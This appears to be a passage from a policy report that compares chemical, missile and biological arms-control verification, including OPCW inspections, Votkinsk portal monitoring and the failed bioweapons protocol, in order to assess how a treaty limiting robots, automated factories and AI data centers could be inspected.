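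An identifier is harder to separate from an AI chip than from a robot. A chip's identifier can be built into the same silicon that does the computing, whereas a robot is an assembly of replaceable parts. If the identifier is in the robot's main computer, an owner can install a different computer. If it is in the frame, the owner can order enough spare arms, legs and motors to build a second robot around an unnumbered frame. Regulators could number several major parts of each robot and record every replacement, as airlines do for aircraft parts, but this would be a lot of work for a machine that may cost no more than a car.

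Inspectors also can't tell from an identifier what has changed since a machine was registered, such as new software or better hands. They would have to examine the machine itself, which is much less convenient than reading a number.

### Machines that lock when moved, and drones that refuse to fly

Some industrial products also have built-in devices that enforce a limit. Several makers of computer-controlled machine tools, including DMG Mori, fit their machines with a sensor that detects relocation. If someone moves the machine, it stops working until the manufacturer unlocks it. This is meant to keep machines sold to civilian factories out of weapons programs.

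These locks show that such a device can work in ordinary commerce. A machine tool weighs several tonnes and rarely moves, so false alarms are uncommon and the manufacturer can afford to send a technician. Fixed robot arms also rarely move. A relocation lock could therefore expose a car plant that moved its arms to another building to make robots, but not one that reprogrammed them in place.

The lock also works only if whoever can open it can be trusted. Exporters use it against foreign customers, so the manufacturer is in a different country from the likely cheater. Under a treaty, many of the machines would belong to the same country as their manufacturer, and the government could order the company to unlock them. Requiring a second key held by international inspectors might solve this, but factory owners would then have to wait for a foreign official before rearranging their equipment.

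Mobile robots need a limit on where they can go, and drones are the closest precedent. For years DJI, the largest drone maker, programmed its drones not to take off in restricted areas, such as those around airports. This probably stopped many careless pilots, but determined ones could buy modifications that removed the limits. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The company could make this change on its own, without altering the drones' hardware.

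A location limit would be harder to build for factory robots than for drones, because a robot inside a steel-roofed building often can't receive the satellite navigation signals that drones can receive outdoors. The robot could instead check for a radio beacon that inspectors had installed at the permitted site, and stop working when the signal disappeared. The owner might move the beacon along with the robot, so the beacon would need its own relocation lock.

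## The record of chemical industry inspections

Identifiers and location locks work only on machines that inspectors know about, and they reveal little about what a factory is making, so inspectors have to go inside to find out. The closest precedent for sending foreign inspectors into thousands of ordinary private factories is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. By the end of August 2025, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

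### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

Many toxic chemicals, like robots, have both civilian and military uses, so the convention bans them by purpose. A country may make them for industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, but not for use as weapons. A new nerve agent made as a weapon is therefore illegal even if it is on no list. A weight limit on robots would leave a loophole, because makers could build machines just under it.

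Inspectors can't see a purpose, though, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and how closely inspectors check them. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted chemicals but have equipment that could make dangerous ones. The table combines notice periods and time limits from the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, with figures from the OPCW's annual report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

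| Category | What it covers | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons and related chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 28 | 11 (39%) | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that could serve in weapons and have limited commercial use | 229 | 42 (18%) | 48 hours | 96 hours |
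| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a history in weapons that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 374 | 10 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The fourth category is the most relevant to robots, because its plants matter only for what their equipment could do. It also accounts for 88% of the sites open to inspection. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, defines the category by output in Part IX of the treaty's verification rules. A government must declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because the best-known nerve agents and mustard gas contain at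 least one of these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

Routine inspections start at 200 tonnes for both kinds of plant. A site that makes 100 tonnes of a phosphorus compound and nothing else therefore appears in the declaration but doesn't get a routine inspection.

Governments collect the information from companies and send it to the OPCW each year by the end of March. For the fourth category they report only the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants, and output within a broad range such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. They don't have to name individual chemicals. The UK National Authority warns companies that inspectors will know little, if anything, about a site's manufacturing before they arrive.

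### How a visit works

OPCW software picks sites in the fourth category at random, with odds that depend on geographical balance, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. No site in this category can have more than two routine inspections a year.

According to the UK National Authority, two to four inspectors land at a designated airport in Britain, where officials check their passports, orders and equipment. The company then briefs them for up to three hours. The inspectors agree on a plan with their hosts and walk through the production areas, control rooms, warehouses, laboratories and waste treatment plant. They may also ask to see the first-aid room and its medicines, presumably because unusual antidotes would suggest that workers handle something more dangerous than the declared product.

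After walking through the plant, inspectors check its records. For scheduled chemicals, they calculate a mass balance, which compares how much of a chemical should be on site with how much is there. Suppose a plant started the year with 10 tonnes, made 100, used 70, sold 25 and lost 3 as waste. It should have 12 tonnes left. If the tank holds 8, the company has to explain what happened to the other 4. At a plant in the fourth category, inspectors check only the total amount it produced.

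Inspectors can also ask for samples. Plant workers take them while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors usually test them on site. But sampling is rare. OPCW inspectors used it in 6 of their 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022.

Companies can protect trade secrets through managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host shields unrelated information. A company might cover a machine with a sheet, log off its computers, put away papers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose which building or filing cabinet to open and the rest stay closed. The UK National Authority advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious. A company that hides something must still show that it is complying in some other way.

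Before leaving, the inspectors write up their findings and go over them with the company and the government. They can record three kinds of problem. For minor errors, such as an outdated company name, they request better information in the next declaration. They record a serious omission, such as an undeclared plant, as an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means that the team could not rule out a violation because records were missing or access was restricted.

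### Coverage, cost and errors

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation pressed for a return to 241. In November 2025, member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The 2027 budget was preliminary, and the Executive Council took another decision on it in October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, so the target may have changed.

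The 200 visits in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 per visit. A visit to a plant in the fourth category took about 8. Assuming an inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, 22 people could do all the industry work. The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. Dividing the verification money by 210 inspections gives €158,000 each, which overstates the cost because the same money also pays for work on old and abandoned weapons. This is cheap for an arms control regime, but members struggle to fund it, and 32 of them were behind on their payments when they adopted the budget.

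Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. They found 11 issues requiring further attention, and after 108 of the 200 inspections they recommended adding information to a declaration. They also found that three sites in the fourth category were not subject to inspection and had incorrect declarations.

Trade records were worse. Both the exporting and the importing country report transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. For 2023, it counted 807 transfers between members that were above the reporting threshold, and 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, even though the chemicals are well known and the reporting system was more than 25 years old. Comparing customs records to find missing chips or robot parts would probably also turn up many innocent discrepancies, and a cheater could hide among them.

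Governments are often late too. Only 72 countries had declared their 2025 activities by the March 31, 2026 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait submitted its declaration for 2024 on March 30, 2026, almost a year late. Such delays may do little harm with chemical plants, which don't change much in a year, but they could matter more with robots, because a fleet can double in that time.

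### The odds of a visit

The convention also limits how many inspections a country has to accept. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 sites and plants in the fourth category can together receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower.

For a country with 1,000 such plants, the formula gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the limit of 20 inspections a year applies. With 20 inspections and an equal chance for every plant, each has a 2% chance of a visit in a given year. The chance that a plant avoids a visit for ten years is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%.

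Because the limit stops rising at 20, plants in countries with the largest industries have the lowest odds.

| Declared plants in the country | Most visits per year | Chance for each plant in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 2% |

These are maximums. The OPCW can't afford to give every country its full allowance of inspections, and the worldwide average for the fourth category in 2024 was 3.1%, which works out to about 27% over ten years.

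Britain's record is consistent with these figures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 organizations in the fourth category and three inspections of such sites in 2025. From 2016 to 2025, inspectors visited British sites of this kind 40 times, while the number of declaring organizations fell from 91 to 66. If each organization had one site and sites were chosen at random, a site listed for all ten years had about a 41% chance of at least one visit.

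Inspectors may also miss a violation when they visit. If they would recognize one only half the time, the 18% in the first example drops to just under 10%. But a government that needs several plants for its scheme runs a much higher risk. If it uses five of the 1,000 plants, the chance that inspectors visit at least one within ten years is about 64%. Random inspection is therefore better at catching large schemes than small ones, which would be useful for robots because a handful of extra robots hardly matters.

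The OPCW makes routine visits only to declared plants, so employing more inspectors would not lead to routine visits at undeclared sites.

### What inspections failed to settle

Syria shows what can happen with undeclared sites. It joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. International teams removed and destroyed them, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared was gone.

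The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its specialists raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. As they pressed for answers, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production facility, four research sites and work on six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. Meanwhile, OPCW investigators documented repeated chemical attacks and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible.

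Sampling helped, but it didn't resolve all of the inspectors' questions. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research center in Barzah, near Damascus. They were still asking about it when they returned six years later, and Syrian officials gave them no new technical information.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. By April 2026 the OPCW (2026) believed that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the weapons program. Its teams had visited 20 of them, taken 19 samples and received more than 50,000 pages of documents.

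Inspectors worked out that the Assad government's declaration was false, but they couldn't establish the full extent of what was missing until that government was gone. The OPCW's statement that the government tried "continually, but unsuccessfully" to mislead it is therefore only half right. As their main penalty within the organization, members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, in 2021. In July 2026 the Executive Council adopted a draft decision on restoring them, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

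Syria was hiding a military program, so its case wasn't mainly a test of the civilian industry checks. But a government that wanted to build robots secretly could also keep the important sites off the list.

Russia's record is harder to interpret. By 2018 it had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. That year someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok in Russia. Britain and its allies blamed the Russian state for both attacks, and Russia denied it. If the accusations are right, Russia either kept some chemical weapons back or made more. Ouvry, a maker of protective clothing, lists the poisonings and Syria as the main causes of tension within the OPCW.

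A few grams of Novichok can kill many people, and no program of factory inspections could be expected to find the small amount an assassin needs. An agreement limiting robots could tolerate some small violations, because 50 secret robots can't replace a country's workforce or start an industrial boom.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection, the procedure for checking undeclared sites. The host can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. According to the UK National Authority, the host would get 12 hours' notice, and a larger team than usual could work around the clock for up to 84 hours.

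As of October 2025, no country had ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW and several governments have only held mock ones for practice. Even though many governments thought Syria was cheating, the OPCW's members dealt with it through special arrangements instead, such as a team to question its declaration and twice-yearly inspections of two research facilities, with access to every room.

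The most likely explanation is political. A government that requests a challenge inspection is publicly accusing another of breaking the treaty. If the team finds nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may also have revealed how it gets its information. The accused could respond with a request of its own.

Challenge inspections may deter some cheating even if no one uses them, but the deterrent is weak if governments don't dare to request one. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on challenge inspections to find hidden chips, and any treaty on robots would need them more. Negotiators could make them less confrontational by giving the inspectorate a fixed number of short-notice visits a year to undeclared sites of its choosing, so that a visit wouldn't amount to an accusation. Host governments would probably resist this, since foreign inspectors could enter any building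 in the country without giving a reason.

### The case for the industry checks

The UK National Authority describes the purpose of routine industry inspections as building confidence and deterring violations. Finding secret arsenals was never their main job. A company that diverted chemicals would have to falsify its production, sales and waste records so that they still agreed with each other, and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. It would have to keep this up for years without knowing when inspectors might come. Even a small chance of a visit may deter a manager who could lose their career if caught.

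National law also puts pressure on companies to comply. In Britain, a company that keeps inadequate records or denies inspectors sufficient access can be prosecuted under the Chemical Weapons Act. But this works only in countries that have such laws. The OPCW's 2025 paper, written for a Middle East conference of 24 states, reports that 14 of them have comprehensive legislation.

Deterrence is difficult to demonstrate because nobody can observe violations that didn't happen. The absence of any "uncertainty" in 2024 could mean that companies were honest, or that a 24-hour visit with five days' notice was too brief to catch a careful cheater. The inspections probably deter companies and rogue employees much better than they deter governments, because a government that decides to break the treaty can provide false records itself, and its own officials escort the inspectors.

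The evidence that companies accept the visits is stronger, at least in Britain. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five inspections in 2025 ended without incident and that the OPCW praised every site for its cooperation. The burden on companies is light, since a visit to an ordinary plant lasts a day, plus up to another day for the report, and may not happen again for decades.

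This acceptance might not extend to more intrusive visits. Governments failed to agree on a comparable system for biological weapons. If inspectors wanted to read a robot factory's software, its owner would have more to protect than the owner of a typical chemical plant.

### What would carry over to robots

A robot treaty could use almost the same tiers, with robot-building lines in the strictest tier, large automated factories in the middle, and ordinary factories with many robot arms in the bottom tier, which would require only brief declarations and rare visits. Governments already report the addresses, main activities and approximate output of more than 5,000 chemical sites, so they should also be able to report each factory's address, main product and a range for its number of robots.

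The ban on purposes would be much harder to copy for robots. Schedule 1 works because nobody has an ordinary commercial reason to own a tonne of sarin, so inspectors who find one don't need to ask what it is for. Robots have no equivalent. A company could have ordinary commercial reasons to want a humanoid that assembles other humanoids, and the machine looks the same whether or not its work is legal. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on numerical thresholds, though a purpose-based ban could still be a useful legal backstop against machines that stay just under them.

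The world has about 4.7 million industrial robots. If each site had an average of 20 (an assumption), there would be 235,000 sites, more than 50 times the number in the chemical regime's fourth category. Visiting 3% of them a year would take about 7,000 visits and nearly 60,000 inspector-days, roughly 26 times as many as the OPCW spent on all its industry inspections in 2024. That would require close to 600 inspectors, each working 100 days a year on inspections. Rich countries could fund this if they considered it urgent, but it is far more than they have been willing to pay for chemical inspections.

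A high threshold for declaration would shorten the list of sites, as the 200-tonne rule does for chemicals, and concentrating on robot-building lines would shorten it too. If the world had 300 such lines, inspectors could visit each one every 18 months at the OPCW's present rate of 200 visits a year.

Large data centers, like those 300 plants, are few enough for inspectors to visit them all. At 200 visits a year, inspectors could cover the estimated 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW in between 20 months and 7 years. If a treaty also had to cover small sites, visiting the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kW would take 50 to 150 years at the same rate.

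Negotiators should not copy the cap of 20 visits per country a year. If China declared 100,000 factories, each would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a visit in any year, or about 1 in 500 over a decade.

The five-day notice period wouldn't work either. A company could use that time to load 1,000 small humanoids into about a dozen large trailers and drive them away. If the rule limited the robots' behavior, the company could replace the incriminating programs within minutes. Moving 10,000 AI chips would take more effort, because their owner would have to disconnect the servers and find another building with enough power and cooling. However, the owner could still change what the chips were computing.

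### Residue, records and software

The most important difference between chemicals and robots is the traces they leave. A chemical can leave residue in pipes, on walls and in waste, which inspectors may be able to find even after workers have cleaned up. A robot arm that assembled robots last week may show no visible sign of that work after switching to car doors.

A company can't count on removing the chemical residue that shows what its plant has made, but it can easily delete a robot's program and activity log. Sampling the residue doesn't show what the plant will make next month, so chemical inspectors can't predict future production any better than inspectors of robots could. Chemical inspectors also take samples very rarely.

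Chips are like robots in that their past work leaves no chemical residue for inspectors to test. The cryptographic commitments that researchers have proposed for data centers would provide a substitute for that evidence. Engineers could try to build something similar into robot controllers, so that each arm kept a permanent record of every program it had run. Millions of existing arms would lack this feature, and inspectors would still need to work out from the record whether an arm's movements had produced a car seat or a robot's hip.

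Material accounting should be easier for robots than for chemicals in one respect, because motorized joints can be counted one by one. Liquids evaporate, react and stick to tanks, so a mass balance always has some error. If a declared plant received 30,000 joints and shipped 1,000 humanoids with 25 joints each, it should have 5,000 left, apart from faulty ones. An inspector with access to the storeroom could check this in a day. This would reveal whether a declared plant had underreported its output, but it would not detect a hidden plant.

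Managed access would suit a limit on the number of robots. An owner could cover the control screens and products while inspectors counted the robot arms. Random selective access could help inspectors check what the arms are doing. Suppose a car plant has 100 work cells, 10 of which are secretly assembling robots. If inspectors choose 10 cells at random and the owner has to uncover them immediately, they have about a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the illegal cells. This assumes that nobody has cleared away the robot parts beforehand, and that risk is another reason to give owners little notice.

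Managed access is hard to apply to a rule on behavior, because inspectors need to see the software that the owner most wants to hide. The neutral data centers proposed for checking AI computations are meant to resolve the same conflict. Chemical inspectors seldom face this conflict, because a sample can show that a nerve agent is absent without revealing how the company makes its product.

### A model for drone makers

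Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has cited the chemical regime as a precedent for controlling machines. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, he discusses terrorists and other armed groups that might turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons. He argues that nobody can stop the necessary software from spreading, so governments have to control the drones themselves. He cites the OPCW's procedures for keeping industrial chemicals out of weapons, and the rules on nuclear materials, as examples of how to do it.

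Russell wants drone manufacturers to check who their customers are, restrict where drones can fly and build in hardware off-switches. He also wants governments to use intelligence to spot anyone collecting large quantities of parts or setting up an assembly line. He doesn't propose inspecting drone factories. He accepts that small numbers of homemade weapons will get through and concentrates on preventing swarms large enough to kill tens of thousands of people or more.

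Russell's use of the precedent is sensible because the chemical regime is best at handling diversion by people whom the government also wants to stop. The manufacturer and the state can both refuse to supply a suspicious buyer. In a treaty between rival governments, however, the state itself might be collecting the parts. The suspected cheater would then control Russell's safeguards, and could order the manufacturer to sell to a secret factory and leave out the off-switch.

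## Missile factory gates and the failed plan to inspect biology

A chemical plant may go decades between one-day inspections. Inspectors at a Soviet missile factory, by contrast, lived outside its gate for 21 years and checked what came out. Governments negotiated inspections for biological weapons from 1995 to 2001 but never agreed on any. The contrast is useful for planning robot inspections because a robot plant shares some features with both a missile factory and a laboratory.

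### Why inspectors went to Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km from Moscow, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles were hard to tell apart because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages looked alike and they left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm.

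The solution was portal monitoring, the continuous checking of everything that leaves a plant through a controlled gate. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the factory. When a railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and X-ray it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

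Opening just eight canisters can give inspectors a useful chance of catching cheating. Suppose the factory shipped 100 missiles a year and 10 were disguised SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one, even without the X-rays. If only one missile were disguised, the chance would be 8%.

The Soviet Union got its own factory gate to monitor, mainly for reciprocity. It was at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The site covered 185 acres (75 hectares), and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors watched all departing traffic, but only vehicles large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage had to go to the inspection area. At first, the threshold was cargo more than 3.68 meters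 long and 1.02 meters in diameter, which inspectors checked with a tape measure and a rod.

### A 21-month wait for the X-ray machine

The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk in July 1988. They spent much of the next year installing traffic gates, cameras and infrared sensors. In January 1989 alone, the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of equipment. The X-ray machine, CargoScan, took longer because Soviet officials had to approve its design and operating procedures.

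The delay led to a confrontation in March 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had raised concerns about X-ray safety and the storage of recordings, and they would not let the Americans scan a departing railcar. It sat under American guard for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviets took it away, and two more railcars left the same day without a scan. The inspectors got the first canister opened, and they examined the other two railcars by hand.

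US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to the factory. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

The dispute ended quickly because both governments wanted the treaty to succeed and inspectors had other ways to check a missile while CargoScan was unavailable. A robot treaty would need similar backups. Arguments about equipment could also waste valuable time, since a robot maker might redesign its product in less time than CargoScan took to enter service.

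### How the monitoring ended

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, kept inspectors at Votkinsk for a different reason. The treaty limited warheads on mobile long-range missiles, which are hard to find once they leave the factory. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that satellites could not watch a factory all the time or always tell which vehicles were carrying missiles. A fence and a single exit for large vehicles let inspectors count the missiles accurately.

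Inspectors could also follow up on the count. *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), a Russian press article published in translation by Watching America, describes how they recorded a new missile's serial number at the gate and then gave notice that they would visit the military unit that was supposed to have it.

The gate count could not show how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before monitoring began. But Woolf writes that after 15 years of counting under START, the United States worried much less about hidden missiles, because any old ones would be aging and probably poorly maintained. Hidden chips and robots would age too, but a hidden robot-building line could replace the robots.

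The last 20 American inspectors left Votkinsk on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cites reports that Washington had asked to continue and Moscow had refused. Russia had a reasonable complaint about fairness, because its inspectors had to leave the Utah plant that made the American Peacekeeper missile when production stopped, while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk.

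The next treaty, New START, only required each side to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile left a factory. The Washington Times (2009) quoted the arms control advocate Daryl Kimball, who said the importance of this change depended on what other monitoring the two sides agreed on, while some Republicans in Congress argued that nothing could replace inspectors' daily presence. In 2023 the US government declared that Russia was refusing inspections, and President Vladimir Putin then suspended Russia's participation, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats. A country can stop sending notifications much more easily than it can remove a team of inspectors, though Russia did both.

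### What a gate would need at a robot plant

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because there was one factory to watch, the product filled a railcar, and the two sides had agreed which exits the product could use. Robot plants could meet the third condition fairly easily, but the first two would be harder.

The staff needed for portal monitoring depends on the number of plants. If each gate needed 30 people, as at Votkinsk, the 300 robot-building lines imagined in the previous section would need 9,000. That is 15 times the roughly 600 inspectors needed for occasional visits to 3% of all factories with industrial robots. Cameras and automatic scanners would reduce the staff needed, and a treaty could start with the five companies that made most of the humanoids in 2025. If each had two plants, 300 people could staff all ten gates. Portal monitoring therefore looks feasible for humanoids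 if production stays concentrated, but not for ordinary factories that use robot arms.

Robots would be harder to monitor at a factory gate than a missile's large first stage because they can be taken out in small parts. A worker could carry a robot's joint out in a backpack. A rule like the one at Magna, which ignored small vehicles, would miss vans full of robot parts.

Smuggling out a few parts would hardly matter, however. A worker who took one joint a day for 250 days would have only enough for ten humanoids with 25 joints each. A large trailer holds about 80 robots in crates of one cubic meter, so one unchecked trailer a week could carry out more than 4,000 a year. Inspectors could therefore scan every truck and van, have the staff park outside the fence, and search only a few people at random. If they also counted the joints going in, they could compare deliveries with finished robots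 without relying on the company's records.

Permitted and banned robots would be much harder to tell apart than the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. X-rays could distinguish the missiles because their stages had different lengths, but a permitted robot and a banned one might differ only in their software. Inspections at the factory gate are therefore a good way to check a rule on how many robots a plant makes, but a poor way to check what the robots do afterwards.

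Inspectors at the gate of a lights-out factory could count the people going in for each shift. That count would be better evidence than satellite pictures of the parking lot, but it wouldn't show whether the factory needed those people.

### A data center gate works in reverse

Inspectors at a missile or robot plant count the products, which are supposed to leave. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose for data centers would check that no chips are removed.

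If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips failed each year, about ten chips a week would leave for repair or disposal, and an inspector could check each one's built-in identifier. There would be little other equipment to check between major upgrades, so one team might be able to watch several sites through cameras. AI chips are small enough to hide in a bag, but a thief would need somewhere with power and cooling to use thousands of them.

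A data center's most important product is a newly trained AI model, which is information and can leave through a network cable instead of the gate. By monitoring the gate, inspectors can confirm that 10,000 chips are still in the building, but they need the logs and network devices described earlier to find out whether the chips have been used for a forbidden training run.

### Why biology seemed impossible to inspect

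The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. In 1994 the members set up a group to strengthen the treaty, which spent the following years drafting a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories and factories.

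Inspecting biology offered none of the features that helped at Votkinsk. As NTI points out, any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. The tanks that grow microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a dangerous program might need only a small building. Counting the product would mean little, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of a microbe from a tiny sample. Staff can also sterilize the equipment and destroy the cultures before inspectors arrive. Any remaining traces may be consistent with legitimate research into vaccines against the same disease.

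Britain and several other governments held practice visits in the 1990s, mostly at sites such as vaccine plants whose managers had agreed to take part. The governments generally reported that inspectors could form a view of a site's work without seeing its trade secrets. The visits are useful evidence about whether companies could tolerate inspections, but weak evidence about whether inspectors would catch a government that was hiding something, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons to conceal.

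Companies' attitudes could also change. The Washington research institute CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from industry to plan further trial inspections. It hoped drug and biotechnology companies would help design the rules, as American chemical companies had done for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The American rejection and the reply to it

In 2001 the new George W. Bush administration reviewed the draft protocol and identified 37 serious problems. According to NTI, US officials concluded that inspections would endanger legitimate biodefense research and expose companies' trade secrets, but would not stop a determined government from building an arsenal. The United States withdrew from the negotiations, which collapsed.

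These objections are consistent, because the inspections could be both too intrusive and too weak. Honest companies would risk losing secrets by letting inspectors in, while a cheating government would do its forbidden work in a building it had never declared.

Other countries in the talks accepted that the draft had flaws but thought it struck a reasonable balance between access and secrecy. Supporters also argued that inspections could be worthwhile without catching every cheater. If inspectors might visit declared plants, a government could no longer use a commercial vaccine factory as cover with little risk. It would need a separate site, secret suppliers and staff who would keep quiet. Each would cost money and give intelligence agencies another chance to find the program.

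The disagreement was partly about the standard that verification has to meet. Woolf writes that the United States has traditionally called a treaty effectively verifiable if militarily significant violations could be detected in time to respond. The biological protocol would probably have failed that test, because even one hidden laboratory could be militarily significant. Woolf writes that verification also aims to make cheating more complicated and expensive, and the protocol might well have done that. Nobody knows by how much, because no country has ever had to evade it.

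The American objection about effectiveness is weaker for robots than for biology. A cheater would need many robots, so raising the cost of each hidden plant would limit the scale of the cheating. The objection about trade secrets is at least as strong for robots as for biology.

### Twenty-five years later

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group can adopt a report only by consensus, and its starting point is modest. Members are supposed to file annual reports as a confidence-building measure. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encourages countries that struggle with this to send partial reports for now. It also says that voluntary openness is no substitute for verification.

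By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of the text, including almost all of the disputed points on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Adopting the text would create another group to discuss verification rather than start inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates were still arguing over whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The United States had raised questions about that wording, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the report at recent sessions.

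The Netherlands, which led the talks on this topic, offered a compromise list of subjects for the new group. According to a United Nations transcript, the subjects were prohibited activities, biological agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. After 55 working days of substantive meetings, members had nearly agreed on what to discuss.

The group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the result in 2027. If the group doesn't agree on the full report, its provisional agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding." Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid progress is unlikely, though they expect an effective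 regime would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

### Where robots and data centers fall

The two cases suggest five features that favor verification. The table applies them to the machines and buildings that an AI agreement might cover.

| Feature | Missiles at Votkinsk | Biological weapons | Robots | Automated plants | Large data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
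| Few sites | Yes, one factory | No, many laboratories and plants | For humanoid makers, but not for users | Only if the treaty covers a narrow type, such as robot-building lines | Fairly few, in the hundreds or low thousands |
| Large product | Yes, it fills a railcar | No, it is microscopic | Partly, since robots come apart | Varies with what the plant makes | No, but chips need power and cooling |
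| Lasting evidence | Yes, missiles last for years | No, staff can destroy it quickly | The machine lasts, but software can change in minutes | Equipment stays, but its use can change | Chips stay, but their past work needs logs |
| Little commercial secrecy | Yes, though military secrecy was high | No | Yes for robots on open sale, but not for their software | No | No, though neutral facilities might help |
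| Political will | Strong in 1987, gone by 2009 | Too weak in 2001, uncertain now | None so far | None so far | Only talks about AI risks |

Large data centers are most like Votkinsk in the number of sites, and robot-building lines are most like it in the kind of count inspectors would make. Robots in use and ordinary automated factories are more like biology, because they are widespread and their owners can switch them between permitted and forbidden work. They are still easier to verify than biology in one important way, because a hidden robot program has to be large to matter and has to keep consuming parts.

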